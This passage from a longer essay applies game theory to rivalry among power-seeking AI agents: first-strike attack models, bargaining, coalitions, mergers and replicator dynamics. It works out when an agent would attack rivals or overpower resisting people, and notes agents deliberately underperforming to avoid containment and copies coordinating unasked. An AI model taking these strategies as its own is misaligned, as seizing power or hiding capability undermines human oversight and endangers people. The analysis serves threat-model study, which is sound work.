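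Dynamite would be worth more if it beat more moves. If it beat all the rival's moves except one, the holder's advantage in the seven-move game would rise to 1/8. If it beat every other move, a sole holder would win every round, though every round would be a draw if both players had it. It would also be worth more against a rival that adapts slowly or can't work out the equilibrium, up to 2/7 against one that doesn't adapt at all. But a holder that played Dynamite every round would lose every round once the rival noticed, so the holder needs to judge how far ahead the rival is thinking, as in the guessing game.

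Luck matters less over many rounds. The player with the 1/35 advantage has about a 94% chance of being ahead after 1,000 rounds. But if the first round that isn't a draw permanently disables the loser, that player survives only about 55% of the time.

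## Attacking rivals first, with and without uncertainty

If one strike can permanently disable a rival, a leading agent may want to attack while it is still ahead. Whether the attack works depends on how long the lead lasts and how quickly each side can prepare. The leader is less likely to want to try if it would lose a lot by failing, or if it could get most of what it wants by bargaining.

### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

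Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a model of such attacks in a draft they wrote for a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety. It has two power-seeking AI agents, a leader and a follower. Each goes through a "takeoff", which ends when it is acting on its own and is able to plan an attack or a defence. Four lengths of time describe the situation:

- **Takeoff time** is how long takeoff lasts, and is the same for both agents.
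- **Lag time** is how much later the follower's takeoff begins.
- **Attack time** is how long an agent needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- **Defence time** is how long an agent needs after takeoff to complete a defence.

An attack permanently disables any agent that hasn't completed a defence, and does nothing to one that has. In the simplest version, the leader attacks as soon as it can and the follower defends as soon as it can. Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the attack comes after takeoff time plus attack time. The follower is safe after lag time plus takeoff time plus defence time. Takeoff time is on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so the leader wins if

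attack time < lag time + defence time

Suppose an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 3 and the lag is 15. Counting from the end of the leader's takeoff, the follower is safe on day 18, so the attack on day 30 fails. If both agents work ten times faster but the lag is still 15 days, the attack comes on day 3 and succeeds, because the follower isn't safe until day 15.3. Making both agents about twice as fast would be enough to reverse the result.

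Slowing both agents down has the opposite effect, which is why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest limiting their resources. In their example, attack time is 100, defence time is 50 and lag time is 51, so the leader only just wins. If scarce resources make both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 but the follower is safe after 126.

The result that takeoff time cancels out conflicts with an argument by Bostrom, who imagined a project with a six-month lead in a takeoff that lasts a year, with most of the progress in the last three months. The leader becomes superintelligent three months before its rival reaches the fast part, and Bostrom thought this would give it a decisive strategic advantage. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, the shape of the takeoff makes no difference, because a completed defence stops any attacker, however capable. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave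 open which assumption is better. Takeoff time also does not cancel out if it differs between the agents, for example because one developer spends longer making its agent safe.

### When the times are uncertain

Nobody knows these times in advance, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two ways of turning guesses about them into a probability. One is to consider every order in which the three times could fall. Suppose we expect the lag to last months, an attack to take days, and a defence to take about half as long as an attack. They assign these probabilities as an example:

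| Order, longest first | Probability | Does the leader win? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Only if lag plus defence exceeds attack |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Only if lag plus defence exceeds attack |

The leader wins whenever the attack takes less time than the lag alone or the defence alone. The probabilities in those four rows add up to 0.92, so the probability of a single winner is at least 0.92.

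The other way is to give each time a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean and a standard deviation (SD), a measure of how far values typically fall from the mean. Suppose the lag has a mean of 15 (SD 3), the attack time 30 (SD 3) and the defence time 3 (SD 1). Lag plus defence minus attack then has a mean of 15 + 3 − 30 = −12 and an SD of √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4. The leader wins only if this quantity is above zero, which is 2.75 SDs above its mean, so the probability of winning is about 0.003. With a mean lag of 60 (SD 3), a mean attack time of 6 (SD 1) and the same defence time, a single winner is almost certain.

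These extreme results depend on very precise guesses. If the standard deviations of the lag and the attack are 10 instead of 3, with the same means, the probability rises from 0.003 to about 0.20. Someone who is unsure about the times should rarely get an answer so close to 0 or 1.

### Weighing the cost of failure

So far the leader attacks automatically. In their next version, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein let it compare the expected value of attacking with that of leaving the follower alone. If the chance of success is *p*, attacking is better when

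*p* × (value of victory) + (1 − *p*) × (value of a failed attack) > value of not attacking

Say victory is worth 100 to the leader and not attacking is worth 50. The chance of success it needs then depends on how bad failure is:

| Value of a failed attack | Chance of success needed to attack |
|---|---|
| 50 | Any chance at all |
| 40 | 17% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −100 | 75% |
| −900 | 95% |

They conclude that the leader will nearly always attack, and the follower will nearly always defend, unless a failed attack would be very bad for the leader. They reason that victory is worth far more to the leader than peace, because a surviving follower could get in its way or even overtake it. A failed attack would waste resources and might provoke retaliation or a refusal to trade, but they consider this only somewhat worse than peace.

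The leader should attack if its odds of success exceed the ratio of its loss from failing to its gain from winning, both measured against peace. At a 92% chance of success, the loss would have to be more than 11 times the gain to deter it. At 0.3%, it should attack only if the gain is over 330 times the loss. If peace were worth 95 of the 100 points, a failed attack worth 80 would be enough to deter a leader with less than a 75% chance. So a leader that already gets most of what it wants might be deterred without the threat of severe punishment.

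The outcome also depends on whether the follower defends. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that defending barely reduces the follower's payoff, so their follower defends whenever a defence might be ready in time. Suppose instead that a defence is sure to be ready in time but reduces the follower's payoff by 1 point. The follower gets 50 if it doesn't defend and the leader doesn't attack, 49 if it defends, and 0 if the leader disables it. The leader gets 100 for victory, 50 for not attacking and 40 for a failed attack.

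If the follower always defends, the leader won't attack. But if the leader never attacks, the follower has no reason to spend points on a defence, which makes attacking worthwhile again. In the only Nash equilibrium, the leader attacks just 2% of the time, even though it would lose only 10 points if the attack failed. The follower goes undefended one time in six, so the leader disables it in about one game out of 300. Attacking is therefore the default only for a leader that thinks a defence would probably come too late.

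### Freedom to choose, and doubt about who leads

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein next let both agents choose between attacking, defending and getting on with other things. The follower's own attack comes after lag time plus attack time. If the leader defends, that attack succeeds only if

lag time + attack time < defence time

This condition is hard to satisfy. With a lag of 15 days and an attack time of 30, the leader's defence would have to take more than 45 days. If the leader attacks instead, it strikes before the follower can. The paper therefore predicts that the follower will attack only if it is very confident that the leader won't.

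They also expect the leader to keep attacking, because they value a failed attack about as highly as a successful defence. This is the weakest step in their argument. A leader that has spent its time on a failed attack faces a hostile rival without having built a defence. The model ends after one round, so the rival never gets to exploit this.

Uncertainty about who is ahead changes more. An agent might be sure that the gap is six months but see only a 50% chance that it is in front. Such an agent is less likely to succeed if it attacks, and more likely to need a defence, than one that knows it is ahead.

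Suppose, using the payoffs above, that an agent needs 30 days to attack and 3 to defend, and is 15 days ahead of or behind a rival that is about to attack. If the agent knows it leads, it gets 100 by attacking and 49 by defending. If it has a 50% chance of leading, attacking is worth 50 on average, because half the time the rival strikes first and the agent gets 0, while defending still guarantees 49. If there is more than a 10% chance that the rival is defending instead of attacking, the agent should defend.

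But this works only if a defence can be ready in time. Suppose the gap is 60 days and an attack takes 6. An agent that is behind will lose to an attacking leader whatever it does, so an agent unsure of its position gains nothing by preparing a defence and may as well attack in case it is ahead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend making agents less sure of their position, but this would do little where gaps are long and attacks are quick.

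### More than two agents

A leader that wants to be the only survivor must beat every rival, and each rival adds another condition that attack time < lag time + defence time. If the leader has a 92% chance against each of nine rivals, and the nine results are independent, its chance of beating them all is 0.92⁹, or about 47%. If all nine run the same flawed software, the chance stays much closer to 92%. This is why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think variety among agents makes a single winner less likely, though they add that it could make the agents harder to align with human interests.

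The leader may also have to divide its resources. If an attack takes 6 days at full effort, preparing nine at once might take 54. A rival that is 60 days behind would still be too late with a 3-day defence, but one that is 15 days behind would be safe on day 18. More agents also means more potential attackers, which makes a defence more valuable to everyone. (The rivals might also act together, which the model leaves out.)

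### Does attacking have the advantage?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it fairly likely that an attack takes less time than a defence, mainly because of research on computer security. The general term for this comparison is the offence–defence balance. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it for wars over territory as the cost of the forces an attacker needs, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. A ratio of 3 means the attacker must spend three times as much as the defender, which favours defence.

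The balance between offence and defence can change as both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled ground invasions and cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. In both models, extra investment favours offence when spending is low and defence when it is high.

A small example shows why. Suppose a system has ten flaws. Attacker and defender search for them separately, and each finds any given flaw with the same probability. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one flaw that the defender has missed:

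| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

When both sides find few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so more searching mostly helps the attacker. Once the defender has found nearly all of them, the attacker has few left to exploit. AI that makes searching easier for everyone could therefore help attackers at first and defenders later. But a lead still matters when both sides find most of the flaws. If the attacker finds 99% of them and the defender 90%, the attack succeeds 65% of the time.

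*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) argues that states are worst off when neither offence nor defence has a large advantage, because they then need a lot of weapons to deter attacks. When defence has a large advantage, states can keep the peace with few weapons. When offence has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short, with relatively small losses. That last result is less reassuring for AI agents if the loser of a short war is permanently disabled.

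A lasting balance between several agents doesn't require perfect defences if attacking is risky enough. Although an attacker needs to succeed only once to defeat a defender, it has to get through every stage of its operation without setting off an alarm. If each stage carries a 5% chance of detection, a five-stage attack goes unnoticed about 77% of the time. If an agent launches five-stage attacks on nine rivals, they all go unnoticed only about 10% of the time.

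Detection deters an attacker only if its rivals or the authorities can punish it and it expects them to. Punishment might not work against an agent that has hidden copies of itself where nobody can reach them. No punishment will follow if the victim was the only one willing to retaliate and can no longer do so.

### Why rivals would usually rather bargain

In all these versions of the model, the leader can only attack its rival or leave it alone, but a real leader could also demand a larger share of whatever they are competing for. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that fighting causes losses on both sides, so both could do better by agreeing to the likely result without a fight.

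Suppose a leader and a follower both want the same computing power, and the winner of a fight would get all of it. The leader would win with probability 0.7, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the total by fighting. Fighting is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to the leader and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to the follower. The leader prefers any share above 0.6 to a fight, and the follower prefers any share above 0.2. Any division that gives the leader between 0.6 and 0.8 is therefore better for both than fighting.

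In general, if the leader's chance of winning is *p*, both sides would accept any share for the leader between *p* minus its own cost of fighting and *p* plus the follower's cost. A more powerful leader gets more, but usually not everything. If its chance of winning were 0.95, though, fighting would be worth less than nothing to the follower, so the follower would do better to hand over all the computing power, and the leader wouldn't have to disable anyone to get it.

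Fearon's result requires that the sides can divide what they want and that neither prefers a gamble to a sure thing of the same average value. Two agents with completely opposed aims can still meet these conditions if each wants as much computing power as possible. But an agent that needs 90% of the computing power to achieve anything has no use for a guaranteed 70%. Fearon thinks that states can usually get around such problems by paying each other or by linking several issues.

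### Hidden strength

Rational rivals can still fight because each hides information from the other. Suppose the leader has secretly found a flaw in the follower's software, so it knows its chance of winning is 0.7, while the follower believes the leader's chance is 0.45. The follower will concede no more than 0.55, but the leader won't accept less than 0.6. Claiming to have found a flaw won't help, because a weaker agent would make the same claim. If the leader reveals the flaw to prove its strength, the follower will fix it.

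Fearon describes a similar problem before the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at 50% if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own untested army. It couldn't convince the Russians without giving away plans it needed in order to win.

A leader may even accept some risk of a fight to get a better deal. Suppose both sides know that the leader would win with probability 0.7, but only the follower knows its own cost of fighting, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. The leader makes one final demand. If it demands 0.70, the follower always accepts. If it demands 0.75, the follower fights whenever its cost is below 0.05, so the risk of a fight is 25%. The higher demand still gives the leader an average payoff of 0.7125, which is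 0.0125 more than the safe demand.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest the opposite, which is to keep AI agents ignorant of one another's capabilities so that they are less confident about attacking. They recognise the conflict and explain that their agents can't make binding deals. Ignorance may well discourage attacks if the only alternative is to do nothing, but if the agents can bargain, ignorance makes it harder to find a deal that both would accept.

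### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fighting can also break out when neither side is hiding anything, because they can't trust each other to keep an agreement. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a shootout, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated play doesn't help here, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

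Suppose the leader would win with probability 0.85 if it struck first, but only 0.55 if the follower did. If fighting costs each side 0.1 of the total, the leader needs at least 0.75 to refrain from attacking. The follower would have a 0.45 chance of winning if it struck first, so it needs at least 0.35. Together they need 1.10, but there is only 1 to divide. In general, no agreement is stable if striking first raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs. Fearon thinks such extreme cases are rare among states, and that a first-strike advantage more often raises the risk of war by leaving fewer workable agreements.

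A shift in power can cause the same problem. Suppose the follower would win a fight today with probability 0.4, but its chance will fall to 0.05 next year because the leader is improving faster. Whoever wins keeps the computing power for good. Fighting today is worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 of the computing power's total value to the follower. If the follower waits, it will be so weak next year that it will have to concede everything. If one year's use is worth a tenth of the total, waiting gets the follower at most 0.1, which is less than 0.3, even if the leader lets it use all the computing power this year.

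The leader would happily promise the follower 0.35 for ever to avoid a fight. Next year, however, it could break the promise, so the follower does better by attacking now. This is a preventive attack. Fearon's general condition for it is

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, δ is how much next year counts compared with this year, and *c* is the declining side's cost of fighting, measured in years' worth of the prize. Here δ is 0.9 and *c* is 1, so the left side is 0.255 and the right side is 0.01.

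Preventive attacks therefore come from whichever agent is losing relative power. This is the follower if capability feeds back on itself strongly enough for the leader to pull away, and the leader if rivals are catching up. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, a follower's attack almost never works because completed defences are perfect and the leader always strikes first. If luck affects the outcome, though, a desperate follower may have some chance.

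IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes such a rivalry between states over artificial superintelligence (ASI). A country with a large enough lead in AI could interfere with its rivals' AI development and eventually gain a decisive military advantage. The think tank therefore expects China to watch American progress closely.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that both of Fearon's reasons for fighting would apply to AI agents. A follower has no reason to give anything to a leader that could attack it anyway, and conceding computing power would make the leader stronger. But the stronger side can also make concessions. Fearon notes that a rising state may have reason to give up some of its new power, as European states did when they compensated one another after gaining territory. A leading agent could similarly hand over chips or share its discoveries. Agents that can read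 each other's code might also be able to make promises they can't break, which states and gunslingers can't do.

### A free-for-all

In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, more agents mean more defence. In another imaginable scenario, many agents have incompatible aims, and each knows that another agent will eventually destroy it unless it wins first. New agents keep arriving, and even an updated version of an existing agent may have different aims and become its enemy. Defences don't last in this scenario, so each agent has to weigh its own growing strength against the growing number of rivals.

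Suppose an agent starts as the only one of its kind and has a 2% chance of overpowering the people who would resist it. If it succeeds, it must then beat any other agents that exist by that time, and each agent is equally likely to win. If its chance against people doubles every year while the number of agents grows by half, it should wait. After about five and a half years, it is almost sure to overpower people and has a 10% chance of beating both them and the other agents. If instead the number of agents doubles every year while its chance against people grows by half, its overall chance drops from 2% to 1.5% in the first year and keeps falling, so it should attack immediately even though it will almost certainly fail.

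So the slowest-growing agents would be the most reckless, which reverses the usual expectation that the strongest agent attacks first. This may be unrealistic, because Fearon's model implies that agents with opposed aims would still prefer an enforceable division of resources to a fight that most of them will lose. If they couldn't enforce one, weak agents might start attacking long before any agent was strong enough to win, and people would probably notice the attacks.

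## Coalitions against the strongest agent

Weaker agents can defeat the strongest one without any agreement if each of them targets it. The simplest example is a three-way duel, or truel. Three shooters take turns until only one is left. The weakest hits its target one time in three, the middle one two times in three, and the strongest every time. They fire in that order, have unlimited bullets, and may aim at either opponent or fire into the air. Flitney and Abbott give the exact results for this case in *Quantum two and three person duels*.

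### The three-way duel

The middle shooter and the perfect shooter aim at each other, because each would rather face the weakest in the final duel. The weakest shooter's best first move depends on its chances in each duel that might follow.

Suppose the weakest shooter fires first against the middle one. It wins immediately with probability 1/3. With probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, both miss and the duel restarts. Its chance of winning, W, therefore satisfies W = 1/3 + (2/9)W, which gives W = 3/7. If the middle shooter fires first, the weakest must survive that shot before its own turn, so it wins with probability 1/3 × 3/7 = 1/7. Against the perfect shooter, the weakest gets at most one turn, so it wins with probability 1/3 if it fires first and 0 if it doesn't.

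The weakest now has three options:

- **Fire into the air.** The middle shooter hits the perfect shot with probability 2/3, and the weakest then fires first against the middle shooter. Otherwise the perfect shot hits the middle shooter, and the weakest fires first against the perfect shot. It survives with probability 2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63, or 40%.
- **Aim at the perfect shot.** If it hits, the middle shooter fires first in the duel that follows. If it misses, it might as well have fired into the air. It survives with probability 1/3 × 1/7 + 2/3 × 25/63 = 59/189, or 31%.
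- **Aim at the middle shooter.** If it hits, the perfect shot fires next and can't miss. It survives with probability 2/3 × 25/63 = 50/189, or 26%.

So the weakest shooter should miss on purpose. The middle shooter then survives by hitting the perfect shooter and winning the duel that follows, which has probability 2/3 × 4/7 = 8/21, or 38%. The perfect shooter survives only if both of the others miss their next shots, which has probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, or 22%. The weakest shooter survives in the remaining 40% of cases, so the chance of survival is highest for the least accurate shooter and lowest for the most accurate.

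This ranking depends heavily on the rules. The table keeps the same three shooters. Its last two rows use formulas from Toral and Amengual, in *Distribution of winners in truel games*, for a version in which a randomly chosen survivor takes each turn:

| Rules | Weakest | Middle | Perfect shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest fires first, missing on purpose allowed | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Weakest fires first, missing on purpose forbidden | 31% | 54% | 15% |
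| Perfect shot fires first | 33% | 0% | 67% |
| Random order, everyone aims at the stronger opponent | 29% | 33% | 38% |
| Random order, everyone picks a target at random | 17% | 33% | 50% |

The weakest shooter misses on purpose and leaves the other two to fight each other, which also helps the shooter who never misses. If the rules forbid deliberate misses, that shooter's chance of winning drops from 22% to 15%.

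Deliberately missing is not always best for the weakest shooter, either. If the two weaker shooters hit only 20% and 30% of the time, the middle one will probably fail to stop the perfect shooter alone. The weakest then survives 28.5% of the time by joining the attack and 27.6% by firing into the air. Even when both aim at the perfect shooter, it survives 45% of the time. Rivals that are much weaker may therefore choose their best strategy and still lose.

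When the rivals are closer in skill, the strongest can do worst even when the firing order is random. *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* gives an example in which shooters with hit rates of 50%, 80% and 100% survive 36%, 35% and 29% of the time. But across many games between shooters drawn at random from every skill level, Toral and Amengual found that the best shots won most often if the firing order was random. If the weakest always fired first, shooters who hit about 57% of the time won most often.

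The strongest agent's chances get worse as the number of shooters grows. Suppose there are ten agents, and a randomly chosen survivor fires each shot. One agent never misses, and the other nine hit half the time. The perfect shooter would win two-thirds of its duels against any one of the others. If all nine aim at it first, it survives about one game in 39,000.

### Coalitions that hold together

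In the duel, the survivors attack each other once the strongest agent is eliminated. An agent that expects to be the next victim may therefore refuse to help eliminate the strongest. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2008) shows which coalitions avoid this problem.

In the basic version of the model, each agent has a fixed amount of power, and nobody can make a binding promise. Any group with more than half the total power can expel everyone else for good, and the same rule then applies among those who remain. The final group divides all the resources in proportion to its members' power, so each member wants the others in the group to have as little power as possible.

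A coalition is self-enforcing if its members wouldn't expel one another after winning together. We can find such coalitions by starting with the smallest. A single agent is self-enforcing because it has nobody to expel. Two agents of unequal power can't form a self-enforcing coalition, because the stronger would expel the weaker. Three agents can, unless one has more power than the other two combined. Any two of the three could expel the third, but the weaker of the two would be expelled next, so it refuses to take part.

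Suppose A, B, C and D have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. D is at least twice as strong as each of the others but has less than half of the total of 22. A, B and C together have 12, enough to expel D, and none of them has more power than the other two combined, so they can trust one another afterwards. D might try to prevent this by offering to join any two of them against the third. But D has more power than any two of them combined and would expel its partners next, so they turn the offer down. A, B and C therefore expel D.

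Small changes to the powers give very different results:

| Powers | Who remains | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4 and 5 | They outweigh the 10 and can trust one another |
| 3, 4, 8, 10 | 3, 8 and 10 | The 8 would expel the 3 and the 4 if the 10 were gone |
| 3, 4, 8, 14 | All four | No smaller group that could win would hold together |
| 3, 4, 5, 13 | 13 only | It outweighs all the others combined |

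In the second case, C's strength is 8 instead of 5. This saves D, because A and B won't help eliminate D if C could then overpower them both. C and D could also form a stable coalition with the agent of strength 4, but they get larger shares with the agent of strength 3, so they exclude the agent of strength 4.

When the rivals have powers of 3, 4 and 5, which total 12, a leader with a power of 11.9 ends up with nothing and one with a power of 12.1 ends up with everything. This is a winner-take-all outcome, but the strongest agent loses when its power is just below the threshold.

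The result also changes if defence has an advantage. Suppose it takes 60% of the total power to expel anyone, instead of just over half. A, B and C have only 55% in the first example, so they can't expel D. C loses its place instead, and the final group is A, B and D, because D now has slightly too little power to expel A and B.

Acemoglu et al. show that if all agents have nearly equal power and a majority is enough to expel the rest, self-enforcing coalitions can have only 1, 3, 7, 15 members and so on, each size being one more than double the previous one. Among ten nearly equal trading agents, the only self-enforcing coalitions with a majority would have seven members. Since each member wants its partners to be as weak as possible, the seven weakest would expel the three strongest.

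### Containing a leader that keeps growing

Power in these examples is fixed, whereas a leading AI agent might use its lead to grow faster. In strategy video games such as *Civilization*, a bigger empire has more land and science, so it can raise more soldiers and conquer more land. Against computer-controlled opponents, a player who gets ahead usually stays ahead. Human opponents understand how growth compounds, so they tend to form alliances against the leader. European states formed coalitions against the strongest among them for similar reasons in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.

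The same could happen among AI agents. A leader that can beat every rival individually may still lose to several of them at once. How much an alliance helps depends on how decisive strength is, which is the exponent m in the contest function. Suppose a leader is twice as strong as each of three rivals, and allied rivals can add their strengths together:

| m | Leader beats one rival | Leader beats all three in turn | Leader beats all three together |
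|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 30% | 40% |
| 2 | 80% | 51% | 31% |
| 4 | 94% | 83% | 16% |

When strength largely determines who wins, the rivals have a good chance if they fight together but little hope if they fight separately. When luck matters more, they do slightly better separately, because the leader then has to win three fights.

The assumption that strengths add up won't always hold. Nine companies can pool their computer chips or refuse to trade with a tenth. But nine mediocre chess players can't match a grandmaster by discussing their moves, and nine agents that all overlook the same software flaw can't protect one another from it. An alliance is more likely to restrain a leader whose advantage lies in resources than one that has made a discovery the others can't reproduce.

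The rivals also have to know which agent to contain. In the random-order duel, the player who never misses survives 38% of the time if everyone knows who is strongest, but 50% if everyone picks targets at random. An agent that its developer hasn't released, or one that deliberately performs below its ability, might stay hidden until it is too late for an alliance to contain it.

Even if every rival sees the threat, each has reason to join a coalition against the leader only if it expects enough of the others to join too. Suppose containing the leader takes at least five of nine rivals. A rival that joins gains 1 point if the coalition succeeds and loses 3 if it fails, because the leader retaliates. A rival that stays out gets 0. It should therefore join only if the coalition's chance of success is above 75%. If it thinks each of the other eight has a 50% chance of joining, the chance that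 at least four do is 64%, so it stays out. At 60% each, the chance is 83%, so it joins. A modest increase in trust can therefore lead all the rivals to join when none would have before, provided they can communicate well enough to build that trust.

The leader's rivals also need to act before it becomes more powerful than all of them combined. Suppose ten agents start with equal power, but the leader doubles its power every month while the others double theirs every four months. The leader becomes more powerful than any three rivals combined after about 2.1 months, and than all nine after about 4.2. Tripling the size of the coalition only doubles the time available, because the leader's advantage grows exponentially. If the leader instead doubles its power every 4 months and the rivals every 4.4, it takes almost 6 years to overtake three rivals combined and almost 12 to overtake all nine.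 Coalitions therefore protect much better against a gradual lead than against a sudden one.

### How the leader might respond

A leader that expects a coalition could strike before it forms. In the example with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, D needs to disable only A. B and C would then have a combined power of 9 against D's 10. A coalition with barely enough power to win fails if it loses its weakest member, so the danger is greatest while the members are still negotiating. (Whether D would risk a first strike depends on its chances and on the cost of failure, as in the two-agent case.)

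The leader could also join a coalition, as the agent with a power of 10 does in the second row of the table of powers. It then helps expel a weaker agent that its partners can do without.

Buying off a member is harder, at least without binding promises. D could offer A half of everything, but once the two had expelled B and C, nothing would stop D from expelling A. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that a leader might still keep an agreement if it had much to gain from trade.

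If all four agents can make binding promises, D's position improves a great deal. It now needs only one partner, since 10 + 3 is more than half of 22. Suppose A, B and C have agreed to share everything in proportion to their power, so A expects 25%. D offers A 30% and keeps 70%. B and C could raise A's share to 40% and keep 30% each, but D could then offer B 35%.

The bidding can go on forever because every division leaves some coalition able to do better. For a division to be safe from a better offer, each pair that includes D would already need to hold everything between them. That is possible only if D has everything and the others have nothing, in which case A, B and C would do better by joining forces.

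Game theorists often measure bargaining power in such situations with the Shapley value. The calculation assumes that the four agents join a coalition one at a time, and that the whole prize goes to whichever agent brings it above half the total power. An agent's Shapley value is its average prize over all possible orders. D gets the prize if it joins second or third, which happens in half of the orders, so its value is 50%. A, B and C get about 17% each. Being able to make binding promises therefore gives D, which would otherwise certainly be expelled, the strongest bargaining position of the four.

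A, with a power of 3, has the same Shapley value as C, with 5, because either one is enough to give D a majority. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein similarly suggest that people might keep some influence among much stronger AI agents by belonging to a coalition, as small states do in international relations. But a member has influence only if it can change the result. A fifth agent with a power of 0.5 would have a Shapley value of zero here, because no coalition would need it to reach a majority.

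### Copies of one model

People and states have to find allies and build trust with them, while copies of one AI model start out with the same abilities and dispositions. Someone who controls all the copies can direct them as a bloc. In August 2026, METR reported that many agents from one developer had acted together without being asked to.

Companies have many employees who pursue their own interests, and the cost of coordinating them is one reason a single company doesn't run the whole economy. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* argues that copies of one AGI could greatly reduce this cost and profitably take over much larger parts of the economy than companies own today. The copies wouldn't need precisely defined goals, as long as they all tried to do what the same person wanted.

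If six of ten equally strong agents are copies serving one person, that person already controls a majority. But identical code doesn't make copies allies when they serve different owners. Two copies negotiating for a buyer and a seller, for example, have opposing instructions. The number of independent players in a contest therefore depends on which agents act together, and may differ from the number of agents or models.

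A bloc can also make other agents reluctant to join an alliance. Suppose A and B, with powers of 3 and 4, are copies that always act together. They now count as one agent with a power of 7, alongside C with 5 and D with 10. C would no longer help them expel D, because the bloc would then expel C. The bloc, C and D therefore all remain, even though no individual agent's power has changed.

### Merging into one agent

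Agents that were built differently could later merge into one. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, likens two AIs that want to cooperate to two companies that could either trade or merge. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they will miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems but increases agency costs, which arise when people acting for others pursue their own interests. Dai suggests that merging might be much more attractive for AIs, which could merge by creating a third AI to serve them both.

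Suppose A and B create an AI that gives 70% weight to A's aims and 30% to B's, to reflect their relative power. If every doubling of computing power is worth the same to each of them, the AI does best by spending 70% of its computing power on A's aims and 30% on B's. But if each values computing power in direct proportion to its amount, every unit counts for 0.7 when spent on A's aims and 0.3 when spent on B's, so the AI spends everything on A's aims. B should therefore insist on an agreed division of resources, or at least check what division the weights would produce.

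Differences in belief can also discourage AIs from merging. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* gives the example of two AIs that find an alien safe with a combination lock. Each attempt to open it costs a dollar, which would otherwise be worth 2 points, and each AI values the contents at 3 points. Each is 90% sure that it has guessed the combination, but their guesses differ. If they stay separate, each makes an attempt, which it values at 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points, more than the dollar's 2. If they merge into an AI that averages their beliefs, the merged AI gives each guess about a 45% chance. It values an attempt at only about 1.35 points, less than the dollar's 2, so it tries neither guess. Both AIs therefore lose by merging, according to their own estimates, even though at least one must be wrong about the combination.

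A merger also needs a way to prevent cheating. The two agents could design their successor together, inspect it, and hand over their resources in small steps, so that neither gains much by stopping halfway. This works only if each can verify what the successor will do, which is difficult if the successor is a large neural network. Programs that can read each other's code might be able to make similarly binding commitments without merging. Such commitments help weak agents form lasting alliances, but as the bidding example shows, they also help a leader find a partner.

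### When a coalition becomes the winner

If A, B and C merge to stop D from dominating them, they may create a dominant agent themselves. A singleton in Bostrom's sense can have several members, but they must act through a single agency. An alliance whose members can still leave or refuse to act therefore isn't a singleton, whereas a permanent merger that has disabled every outsider is one, even if it serves the aims of all three founders.

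The difference between a loose alliance and a merged agent may hardly matter to outsiders. Either would disable D just as much. *AGIs as collectives* points out that a cooperating group of AGIs would be more capable than any of its members, so it might be useful to think of the group as one AGI. It compares this with how humanity looks to chimpanzees, whose fate depends on what people can do together.

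Mergers might also stop when only two blocs are left, each too strong for the other to absorb easily. The outcome would still be multipolar, but the weaker bloc would have no third party to turn to. In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, if a bare majority is enough to expel a rival, a bloc with 51% of the power expels one with 49%.

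## Why winning matches does not mean taking over a population

If people keep copying the agents that earn most and stop running the others, one type of agent can replace all the rest without attacking or expelling them. Its success then depends on what it earns on average against everyone it meets, including copies of itself.

### The replicator equation and evolutionary stability

The replicator equation describes how a type's share of a large population changes:

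dx/dt = x · (w − w̄)

Here x is the type's share of the population, w is its average payoff, and w̄ is the average across the whole population. If a type makes up 20% of the population and earns 3 when the average is 2.5, its share grows at a rate of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, or ten percentage points per unit of time. The share of a type that earns less than the average shrinks. The equation can't introduce a type that isn't already in the population.

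A type's payoff usually depends on the mix. Take the earlier ten-round matches between tit-for-tat players and permanent defectors. If tit for tat has a share x, its players average 30x + 9(1 − x) points (30 against their own kind and 9 against defectors), while defectors average 14x + 10(1 − x). Tit for tat earns more if x is above 1/17, or about 6%. Above that share it takes over, and below it, it dies out. (In a large population we can ignore the fact that no agent plays against itself.)

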